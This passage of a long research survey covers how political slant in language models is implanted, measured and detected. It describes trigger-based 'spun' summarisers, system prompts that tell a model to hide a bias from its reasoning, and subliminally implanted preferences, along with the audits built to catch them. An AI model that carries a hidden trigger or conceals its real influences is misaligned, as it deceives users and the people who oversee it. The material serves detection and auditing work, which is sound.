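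### Aiming for one of five positions

Examples seem better at moving a model to one side than at placing it precisely. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) fine-tuned three small models towards five positions in American politics: progressive left, left, centre, right and conservative right. They collected statements by 447 politicians and assigned each politician to a position based on whose bills the politician had co-sponsored. They used GPT-4o to turn the statements into questions and answers, then trained each model first on a broad side and then on a specific position.

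Models fine-tuned on distant political positions were clearly separated. On the economic axis of the Political Compass questionnaire, which runs from −10 to 10, the progressive-left and centre models were 7.4 points apart. Telling models that had not been fine-tuned which position to adopt had produced a gap of 2.4. Neighbouring positions mostly overlapped, with gaps of 1.0 between progressive left and left and 1.9 between right and conservative right, neither statistically significant. Giving the fine-tuned models an explicit instruction as well helped little.

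The training data covered many political issues, so this isn't evidence of spread to subjects outside the training data. It suggests that such models learn a general outlook more easily than the differences between neighbouring outlooks, which fits the results of Graham and colleagues. Paschalides and colleagues tested the models on political tasks, so their results don't show what the training did to other abilities.

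### Checking opinions as well as abilities

An unchanged capability score doesn't show that a model's other opinions are unchanged. MMLU and GSM8K questions have one correct answer, so a slant has little chance to appear. The right-leaning economics model lost half a percentage point in mathematics while its answers on criminal justice moved by almost a third of the scale. Das and colleagues' MMLU results show that most of their models could still answer exam questions, but they don't show whether a model trained to criticise OpenAI had also changed its view of other companies.

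A developer who wants to limit this side effect has to ask the model for its opinions on subjects outside the training data, before and after training. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that this test can detect shifts only on the subjects it includes. Their ordinary examples contained no political content, so adding the original model's answers to political questions might better preserve its other opinions. A KL penalty on such questions would serve the same purpose, but they tested neither method.

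It is uncertain whether training with a scorer causes the same spread. Graham and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning to future work. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov didn't measure their models' stance on unrelated issues.

Training with a scorer could spread slant to other subjects either less or more than training on examples does. A sentiment scorer rewards cheerful wording, which is only weakly related to the writer's politics, so it might cause less spread than 200 essays by an imaginary conservative economist. A stance scorer could cause more. If it rewards opposition to a carbon tax, the easiest way for the model to raise its score may be to write like the people who usually oppose one, and it could also adopt their views on crime and immigration.

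## Measuring a change in slant

When the same scorer is used to train and grade a model, as with the spun models and GRADE, the model may get a high grade only because it has learned to write texts that the scorer misjudges.

Suppose a sentiment scorer gives the label "positive" to 90% of positive summaries and, by mistake, to 10% of the others. If 40% of a model's summaries are really positive, the scorer reports

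$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$$

If training raises the true share from 40% to 60%, the scorer's estimate rises from 42% to 58%. The measured change of 16 points is smaller than the real change of 20, but in the right direction. Comparing the trained model with the original, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did, is therefore reasonable when the scorer is merely inaccurate.

The comparison fails if training changes the scorer's error rate. If the model learns wording that the scorer wrongly labels positive, the rate of such mistakes might rise from 10% to 37%. The measured share would then be 58% even though the true share is still 40%, and the ratings alone wouldn't show whether the slant or the error rate had changed. The spun GPT-2's repeated "fantastic" suggests that some of its measured gain came from such errors, though two printed samples can't show how much.

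### Independent scorers, model judges and human raters

The simplest remedy is to grade with a scorer that wasn't used in training. Independent classifiers rated BOLT's output less positive than the guiding scorer did. A scorer's independence depends on its training data as well as its weights. The two sentiment scorers in the spinning study had different architectures but were trained on the same Yelp reviews, so both might score text too high if it sounds like an enthusiastic restaurant review.

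A language model can also judge slant by following written instructions about what counts as slanted. Using judges from different makers reduces the risk that a judge favours text like its own. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes such a check, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded pairs of answers from six models, including itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 94% of the time. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

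Graders can agree closely and still measure different things. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the Claude and GPT-5 graders differed most on Llama 4. When one answer in a pair was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, GPT-5 sometimes passed the pair and Claude failed it. The two graders' overall scores for the six models had a correlation of 0.86 for even-handedness and 0.76 for acknowledging opposing views, though 0.76 isn't statistically significant with only six models.

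Judges from different companies can also share a lean. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classed neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Two judges with the same tendency would agree and both be wrong. This matters more for claims about how far left a model is than for claims about whether it has moved, because a judge that makes the same error before and after training still measures the difference.

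Using human raters avoids relying on another model to judge slant, but it costs much more. For *Measuring perceived slant*, 10,007 Americans each compared 18 pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The raters, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and the raters saw less slant. These ratings measure perception, so a rater might call an accurate statement slanted because they dislike it. The researchers think this doesn't explain their results, since most of the topics involve trade-offs between values that facts can't settle. Collecting 180,000 human judgements after every training run is impractical, but a developer can collect a few hundred to check whether an automated judge agrees with people.

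### Five instruments

The choice of inputs, and of what to compare, determines which kinds of slant a judge can find:

| Instrument | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer average over many outputs | A general shift in sentiment or stance | Slant on rare subjects; opposite slants that cancel out |
| Paired inputs that differ in one name | Slant tied to that name | Names nobody tested; slant that affects both inputs equally |
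| Political questionnaire | Which side a model picks when it has to pick | Slant in longer answers; often also refusals |
| Open-ended requests | Slant in tone, argument and coverage | Whatever the grading instructions leave out |
| Whole-distribution comparison | Almost any change in the pattern of outputs | Which changes are political, and often their direction |

An average is a poor way to find a targeted slant. If one article in 200 mentions the trigger, a 24-point rise in positive summaries of those articles raises the overall positive share by 0.12 points. Even a general shift takes many outputs to detect. A developer needs about 2,400 summaries from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 41% to 45%.

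Paired inputs, as in the differential testing of spun models, solve this problem for a name that the developer already suspects. The developer runs the old and new models on each article $x$ and on a copy $x^*$ containing the name, then computes

$$\Delta = \big(S_{new}(x^*) - S_{new}(x)\big) - \big(S_{old}(x^*) - S_{old}(x)\big)$$

where $S$ is the share of outputs with the slant. Suppose the name raised the old model's positive share from 40% to 46% and raises the new model's from 42% to 61%. The change due to training that is specific to the name is 19 − 6 = 13 points. Comparing only the new model's outputs with and without the name would give 19, and comparing the two models only on articles with the name would give 15. Using the same articles throughout also removes much of the noise, because a grim article is equally grim in every condition. The remaining difficulty is that names carry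 information. A summary should change if the article is suddenly about a convicted fraudster instead of a senator.

Anthropic's evaluation swaps the political side of a request instead of a name, for instance by asking for an argument in favor of Democratic healthcare policy and then one in favor of Republican healthcare policy. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and a pair passes if the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports 95% for the newer Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

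The test detects unequal help, not a lean in the model's own answers. A model could help both parties equally well and still favor one when answering for itself. Grok 4 scored 96% on this test, while the later Grok 4.7 named Republicans in 92% of its answers on Convovo's forced-choice test. This contrast is only suggestive because the versions differ.

### What questionnaires measure

Questionnaires are popular because they have fixed questions, short answers and a ready-made scale. They can also match a particular country's politics. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes how researchers placed statements from the Danish candidate tests of 2022 and 2026 on two political dimensions, then gave them to several leading models.

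*Templated or fully synthetic?* objects that a forced choice limits what a model can express and looks nothing like an ordinary request. It also cites findings that results change with the wording of a question and the order of the options, and that models answer the same question differently when it is open-ended. When measuring a change, this instability is partly noise, which a developer can reduce by using many wordings before and after training. But more wordings don't make a forced answer representative of what the model writes when a user asks for help with a letter.

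Scoring raises a separate problem. Agreeing with an extreme statement reveals more about a position than agreeing with a mild one, but many questionnaires simply add up the answers. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, use item response theory, a method from educational testing that allows for this. In its simplest form, the probability of agreeing with a statement is

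$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's position, $b$ is the position at which agreement becomes more likely than not, and $a$ is how sharply the statement separates the two sides. With $a = 1$, a centrist model (θ = 0) agrees with a mild statement at $b = -1$ 73% of the time and with an extreme one at $b = 2$ 12% of the time. Wachter and colleagues also treat a model's willingness to answer separately. Otherwise, a model that declines every question could look like a centrist, and training that only made a model more willing to answer could look like a change of opinion.

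### Open-ended requests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test made of about 500 questions. Each of its 100 topics has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal wording to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
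- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Among the older models, o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107) scored highest, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions moved the answers most. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, didn't score zero, so a score of 0.1 is hard to interpret by itself.

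This evaluation also has a circularity problem, because OpenAI built it to train its models as well as test them, and an OpenAI model does the grading. If the same grading instructions shaped the GPT-5 models' training, part of the 30% improvement could come from the models learning to avoid what the grader penalizes. Anthropic has a milder version of this problem because it rewards Claude for traits such as discussing politics objectively and then uses Claude as the main grader. Cross-checking the results with GPT-5 helps, as does publishing the prompts and grading instructions so that others can rerun the test.

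### Comparing whole distributions

Two models can have the same average slant and behave very differently. On a scale from −3 to +3, a model that always scores 0 has the same average as one that scores −2 half the time and +2 the other half. One measure that separates them is the energy distance:

$$D = 2\,E|X - Y| - E|X - X'| - E|Y - Y'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are the scores of two answers from one model, $Y$ and $Y'$ are those of two answers from the other, and $E$ denotes the average. In this example, the three averages are 2, 0 and 2, so $D$ is 2. It would be 0 if the distributions were identical.

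The same formula works with distances between numerical representations of the texts, so it can detect changes that no judge was told to look for. It also responds to changes in length or layout, which have nothing to do with politics, so someone still has to read the outputs to find out what changed. Statistical audits for hidden steering, covered in the next section, rely on such comparisons.

Researchers also compare models' answers with those of a human population. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that such comparisons usually treat each question separately, and proposes a measure that accounts for correlations between answers. Suppose half of a population wants higher taxes, half wants stricter gun laws, and these are mostly the same people. A model that answers both questions at random would match both percentages but not the overlap between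 the two groups.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compares the distribution of language in chatbots' text with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress, which shows the political direction of any difference. Rozado also examined the chatbots' policy recommendations, their sentiment towards public figures and their questionnaire answers. He found with all four methods that most chatbots leaned left. Agreement between different methods is better evidence than a high score on any one of them, though the models he tested are now old.

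### Selection, framing and sourcing

Slant by omission is the hardest kind to measure. The spun summariser covered the rescue of four farmers but left out the evacuation of a town, and a judge who read only the summary would have found nothing wrong with it. To notice the omission, the judge also needs the article, or at least the original model's summary of it. Slanted framing can also be hard to detect from a single text, because "tax relief" and "tax cuts" may look equally neutral until someone counts which term a model uses for which party.

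An auditor can measure some aspects of slant without a judge by recording how often each side's facts appear, which candidate comes first and which sources the model cites. IBTimes UK reports that in Convovo's test, Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. ChatGPT relied on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. ChatGPT more often searched for positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched for immigration, taxes, crime and energy. ChatGPT also searched more often for Democratic candidates, sometimes overlooking their opponents. OpenAI's own evaluation leaves out web search, so it would miss these differences.

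### An audit in users' own accounts

Most audits send questions to a model through an API, the interface for software developers, which bypasses the consumer product's instructions, search tools and memory. It isn't clear how much this affects the results. After a test of election facts, Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active through the API (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). The researchers replied that they had compared the API with the website and found similar results.

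Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy avoided the question in its memory study by testing people's actual accounts. According to CITP Blog, the 160 ChatGPT users lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, a browser extension sent questions through each person's account about the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The participants had told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT.

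Each account received every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without access to the memory setting.

The repetition matters because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. The researchers measured how much answers with memory differed from answers without it, then subtracted how much two answers without memory differed from each other. The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory therefore changed the answers, but this measure doesn't show the direction of the change, since more erratic answers would have a similar effect. A separate comparison measured the direction and found the shift mentioned earlier, 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

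CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports a repeat with 167 users between November 11 and 14. Memory again changed the answers, this time by 0.16 standard deviations. The shift towards the user's party was 0.08 (p = 0.07), so this part of the finding is less certain.

The effect of memory was small compared with the overall slant the judges found. Before the election, the average answer was 0.71 points from neutral, and answers to a set of news questions averaged −0.93, on the Democratic side. But if both judges tend to read neutral text as left-leaning, as Sakhawat and colleagues' results suggest they might, part of the −0.93 comes from the judges' own bias. That bias would affect the memory results less, because the same judges rated both sets of answers.

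### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, The Washington Post put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Business Today gives the results for four of them:

| Model | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
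| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers. Arya, which the social network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, did so in 50%.

These percentages depend heavily on how the Post asked. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports a replication showing that the Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. Removing those conditions one after another changed the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

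| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without questions about fringe positions | 15.8% | 0.0% |

The last row includes only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes, for example, a question about using the military to conquer territory for resources. Rejecting conquest had counted as left-leaning, although most Republicans would probably reject it too.

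The scoring rule affected the results as much as the questions did. Model judges also checked the 95 GPT-5.5 answers behind the 15.8% figure for any preference between the two sides. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6%, though they rated only 10.5% as solidly left. Opus 4.8 showed a leftward preference in 29.5% of its answers. GPT-5.5 therefore usually mentions both sides and usually favours one of them, but a test that records only which arguments appear can't detect that preference.

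The Post's result still has some value despite the replication. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers under the same word limit, so the limit alone doesn't force one-sided answers. Comparing models under the same conditions is more reliable than relying on any single percentage, although the sample is small. The Post's figures are consistent with 30 questions per model, which would give GPT-5.5's 80% a margin of error of about 14 points.

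Princeton's and the Post's results can't be compared on one scale. The Post measured a model's default answers under artificial limits, while Princeton's main result is the difference that the memory setting makes in real accounts. A chatbot could do badly on the Post's test and still show no effect of memory.

### Slant without a known cause

Neither audit can show why a model leans as it does. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society, told NPR (*People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, 2026) that companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, so possible biases are hard to know. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* suggests that models may lean left because they learn to defer to expert institutions, serve users in countries where American liberal positions are mainstream, and learn to be agreeable and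 avoid harm. Training against bigotry may also make them wary of ordinary conservative views that appear near it online, and developers may not notice a lean that they share. None of these causes requires anyone to have wanted a left-leaning model.

The Decoder infers deliberate intervention in one case, where Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights, matching the public position of its owner, Elon Musk. The inference is weak because Grok gave only right-leaning arguments in a third of its answers, and some of those were likely to match Musk's views even without intervention. When Grok praised Hitler in 2025, the cause became known because xAI disclosed the instructions behind it. The outputs alone could not have shown whether xAI had edited the prompt or changed the training.

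An audit can establish a cause only for something the auditor can vary. Princeton's researchers could switch ChatGPT's memory on and off, so they can attribute the difference between the two conditions to memory. They couldn't do the same for a larger change after the election, when ChatGPT named a better match for the user's priorities in 34 of 616 voting-advice answers, up from 2 of 576. Half of the 34 came with memory on, so memory is an unlikely cause. But the election was over, the questions were now in the past tense, and ChatGPT had stopped citing Democracy Works, an official voting-information source that had appeared in 78% of its voting-advice answers before the vote. According to CITP Blog, the researchers can't tell which of these changes mattered. A developer is better placed to find the cause because it can run the same test on saved copies of the model from before and after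 each stage of training.

### Effects on readers

Slant can influence readers even when every statement is accurate. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (*PNAS Nexus*), Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,912 Americans. Each participant read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

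| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. A value of 0.14 means that the average reader of the default summaries was more liberal than about 56% of the Wikipedia readers, compared with 50% if there were no difference. For the liberal framing, the figure is about 61%.

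The default result is the most interesting because nobody had asked GPT-4o for a slant, but the evidence for it is weak. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.10 difference is roughly 0.01 to 0.19. The effect wasn't significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a Bayesian analysis moderately favoured no effect in each group. An overall effect of 0.10 is hard to reconcile with no effect in any group, so either the effect is small in all of them or the overall result is partly due to chance. The liberal framing had a clearer effect, moving all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives.

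Writing with a slanted assistant seems to have a larger effect. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. Dolan (2026) describes them in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. Some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured such tests, each about 24 words long. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

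The second experiment, with 1,097 people and GPT-4, measured opinions weeks before the writing task as well as after it. It covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, but the control group's didn't. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference.

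Half a point is several times the shift from GPT-4o's default history summaries. If the standard deviation is 1 to 1.3 points, as it often is on such questions, d would be roughly 0.35 to 0.5. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the essay writers had a deliberately one-sided assistant and answered a question about the exact issue they had written on, whereas the history readers answered broader questions. Both studies measured opinions soon after exposure, so it is unknown how long the effects last. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,004 participants that varied whether a summary on a mock search page stressed benefits or harms. These summaries also influenced opinions.

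Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of the people who received the biased suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Human raters can therefore miss slant in a text even when it influences them. The raters in *Measuring perceived slant* may have noticed more because they compared two answers side by side, which makes a missing argument easier to spot.

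None of these experiments shows how much a spun summary changes readers' opinions, or how that change relates to a score on a slant test. A developer could measure this effect by giving one group of readers the original model's summaries and another group the spun model's, then comparing their opinions. Each group would need about 800 readers for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.14.

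## Detecting and removing an implanted slant

The audits in the previous section look for a lean on subjects that the auditor has chosen. A slant that someone has deliberately implanted is harder to find, because the auditor usually doesn't know which name or subject triggers it. What an auditor can do depends on what they have:

| What the auditor has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Outputs and a list of suspected triggers | Inserting each name and looking for unusually large changes |
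| Outputs from before and after a suspected change | Testing whether the answers have shifted |
| Outputs and a collection of typical inputs | Searching for details that change the model's decisions but don't appear in its stated reasoning |
| The original, clean model | Exaggerating the difference between the two models, or replacing suspicious words during generation |
| The suspect model's weights | Retraining the model |

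### Inserting suspected names

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a test for spun models in which the auditor only sends inputs and reads outputs. The auditor needs a list of names that might be the trigger, but doesn't need to know whether the slant is positive, toxic or something else. Standard defences against backdoors don't work on spun models because they assume that every input has one correct answer, which the trigger changes.

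The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of articles, then on copies of them that contain a candidate name.
2. Use a separate model to turn each output into an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole text.
3. Measure the distance between the two outputs for each article, and average these distances over all the articles.
4. Repeat this for every candidate and look for names with an unusually large average.

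A name counts as an outlier if

$$\frac{x - M}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}} > 2.24$$

Here $x$ is the name's average distance and $M$ is the median of these averages over all the candidates. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the absolute differences between the candidates' averages and $M$. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the data follow a normal distribution. The formula uses medians because a single extreme name hardly changes them, but would inflate an ordinary standard deviation and so be harder to detect.

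Suppose the median is 0.20 and the MAD is 0.02. A candidate with an average distance of 0.35 scores 0.15/0.0297, or about 5.1, well above the threshold. Any name with an average distance above about 0.27 would count as an outlier.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the test on three summarisers that they had spun towards different goals, all with "Twitter" as the trigger. The candidate triggers were the names of 40 Fortune 500 companies, each a single token in the summariser's vocabulary. The test correctly identified the models as spun and "Twitter" as the trigger. "Facebook" also scored high, probably because the two names have similar meanings. This may not have been a false alarm, since the model may have learned to slant its summaries of articles about Facebook too, even though nobody had chosen that name as a trigger. An auditor could check by reading or scoring those summaries.

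The trial gives no false-alarm rate for clean models, and the threshold makes some false alarms likely. If the distances were normally distributed, each harmless name would have a 1.25% chance of scoring above 2.24. With 40 names, a clean model would have about a 40% chance of at least one outlier. A score of 5 is therefore much stronger evidence than a score of 2.5. "Twitter" was a fairly easy trigger to find because it produced one of the strongest slants in the earlier experiments.

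The test's main limitation is that it needs a list of candidate names that includes the trigger. Each name requires another pass through all the articles, so testing 40 names on XSum's 11,332 test articles would take about 465,000 summaries. The choice of names also affects the test's sensitivity. Companies are fairly interchangeable in a news story, but a list that mixed them with dictators and football clubs would probably give more varied distances even on a clean model. If that raised the MAD to 0.05, the candidate at 0.35 would score only 2.0 and go undetected. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also note that training a model to pass the test weakens its slant.

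### Comparing answers before and after a change

An auditor who has no suspected names can still monitor a model over time. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a test that Levin and colleagues designed to check whether two services use the same system prompt. The test requires only outputs, but some must date from before the suspected change.

The auditor asks the model a few open-ended questions about a topic, several times each, and later repeats them to get a second batch of answers. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five questions for each experiment. The auditor then embeds all the answers, averages the embeddings in each batch and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

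A permutation test then checks whether the similarity is lower than chance would explain. For each question, it pools the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the similarity. The p-value is the share of random splits with a similarity at least as low as the real one. If 8 of 1,000 random splits have a similarity that low, the p-value is 0.008, below the 0.05 threshold that Kröger and Barkett used.

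They simulated steering by editing the system prompt. Some edits gave the model a religious belief. Others made it believe a conspiracy theory and told it to let that belief influence its answers without mentioning it. The models with the conspiracy belief were asked about politics in general, not about the theory. A third experiment used the long system prompt xAI published for Grok 4 and a version of it rewritten from a conservative Christian point of view.

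| Change to the system prompt | Models | Changes detected | False alarms without a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Christian version of the Grok 4 prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Overall, the test detected 98% of the changes and gave a false alarm in 2.6% of the comparisons without a change. All 37 detections in the Grok result were of the same edit, so that result doesn't show how well the test detects other edits.

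The false-alarm rate also makes the test look better than it would in practice, because it applies only when the prompt hasn't changed at all. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that the test reacts to harmless edits too, and cite Levin and colleagues' finding that even typing errors in a system prompt can be detected. Companies edit their prompts and update their models for many reasons, so they need to know how often a harmless edit sets off the test, which these experiments don't measure. Frequent checks add more false alarms, and at a threshold of 0.05, checking ten topics a day would produce about 15 a month even if nothing had changed.

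The test can't find a slant that was already present when the auditor collected the first answers. It may also miss opposite shifts that cancel out in the average. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to the system prompt, so the test's sensitivity to a slant from fine-tuning is unknown.

### Searching for influences that nobody listed

A language model can also propose biases to test for. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for details that change a model's decisions but that the model doesn't cite in its written reasoning. The search needs the model's outputs, including that reasoning, and a collection of typical inputs, such as loan applications.

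A language model reads 30 of the inputs and suggests concepts that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion. For each concept, it also writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it. Another model then discards concepts whose edits change something else as well, which eliminated 42% of the candidates. The model under test decides on both versions of each application, and the search counts the pairs in which the two decisions differ. If $b$ applications succeed only with the concept present and $c$ only with it absent, McNemar's test computes

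$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

With $b = 120$ and $c = 80$, the result is 8, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. That is usually significant, but a search that tests many concepts will find some low p-values by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the threshold of 0.05 by the number of concepts. With 50 concepts, the threshold is 0.001, so this example fails. A concept that passes counts as unmentioned if it appears as a stated reason in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

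To measure the detection rate, they used system prompts to plant biases in Gemma 3 27B. In 40 cases the model had to hide the bias from its reasoning, and in another 40 it had to state it. The search found 34 of the hidden biases (85%), identified their direction correctly each time, and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. It missed the other six because the step that checks the reasoning wrongly flagged ordinary financial language as a mention of the bias.

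The correction for multiple tests is designed to keep the chance of any false finding in a run at or below 5%. The tests with planted biases don't measure how often the search reports a bias in an unbiased model. In five repeated runs on the loan task, the search never reported contradictory biases. However, only 67% of all the biases it reported have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. That is surprisingly low for findings that passed such a strict test, unless the intervals were calculated without accounting for the pairing of the applications.

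In unmodified models, the search found mostly small effects. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. This effect could have arisen without anyone planting it, and the search doesn't show whether an influence was implanted or accidental. It also doesn't show whether an influence is unfair or a legitimate reason that the model left unstated.

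The main experiments covered yes-or-no decisions about job candidates, borrowers and university applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues say that another measurement, such as a toxicity classifier's rating, could replace the decision. With a sentiment or stance scorer, the same procedure could look for triggers in a summariser and supply the list of candidates for the outlier test. It would still miss any trigger that the proposing model didn't suggest, and a model is more likely to suggest "mentions a technology company" than the name of one new politician.

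### Amplifying a hidden preference

An auditor who has the base model that a suspect model was trained from can compare the two models' probabilities, which may differ even when both models write the same words. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach on models that show a preference only when someone asks about its subject. The auditor also needs the suspect model's output logits.

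The implanted slant came from a copy of Llama 3.2 3B that was told always to name the owl as its favourite animal. Another copy, without that instruction, was trained to match the first copy's probabilities while continuing sequences of numbers. The training text never mentioned owls. The experiment used the second copy from a stage of training at which it often named the owl when asked about animals but didn't mention it elsewhere. The same method gave another model a preference for the soft drink Fanta.

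The detection method trains a "cartridge", a small set of keys and values, the same kind of vectors that PPLM adjusts. The software places them before the prompt at every layer, as if the model had already processed some extra text. The original model's weights stay frozen, and the auditor trains only the cartridge, using 5,000 ordinary requests, to minimise

$$E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{suspect}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{cartridge}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

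where $\pi_{cartridge}$ is the original model with the cartridge attached. A cartridge of 16 tokens is too small to reproduce every difference between the two models. According to Talaei and colleagues, it therefore captures the strongest consistent difference, the preference, and loses the many weaker ones that kept the preference from showing on other subjects. The original model with the cartridge then reveals the preference more readily than the suspect does, so the auditor questions this combination instead.

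An automated auditing agent called Petri did the questioning, in 30 separate conversations per model. The table gives the share of conversations in which it correctly named the preference. The last two columns show what happened when Talaei and colleagues trained LoRA adapters or a full copy of the model instead of a cartridge:

| Model and preference | Suspect model | Cartridge | LoRA | Full copy |
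|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, owls | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Fanta | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
| Qwen3 4B, owls | 12% | 40% | 7% | 23% |
| Qwen3 4B, Fanta | 8% | 47% | 7% | 3% |

With another auditing agent, the cartridge raised detection on Llama from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta. The LoRA adapters and full copies mostly learned the preference too, but they had enough capacity to learn the concealment as well. Among cartridges of 4 to 64 tokens, the 16-token version worked best. The method also achieved 93% detection on an owl model that was later trained further in mathematics.

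False alarms are a serious problem for this method. Talaei and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for clean models, but Petri reported an unplanted bias in favour of nuclear energy in about 25% of conversations. If one report were enough to flag a model, 30 conversations would flag nearly every model. Talaei and colleagues therefore look at how often the conversations agree on a preference. Even so, the 40% detection rate for owls on Qwen isn't far above 25%. Petri was also told that the model had a hidden preference, which probably made it more likely to report one. Running the same procedure on clean models would show how much agreement is needed to distinguish an implanted preference from a false alarm.

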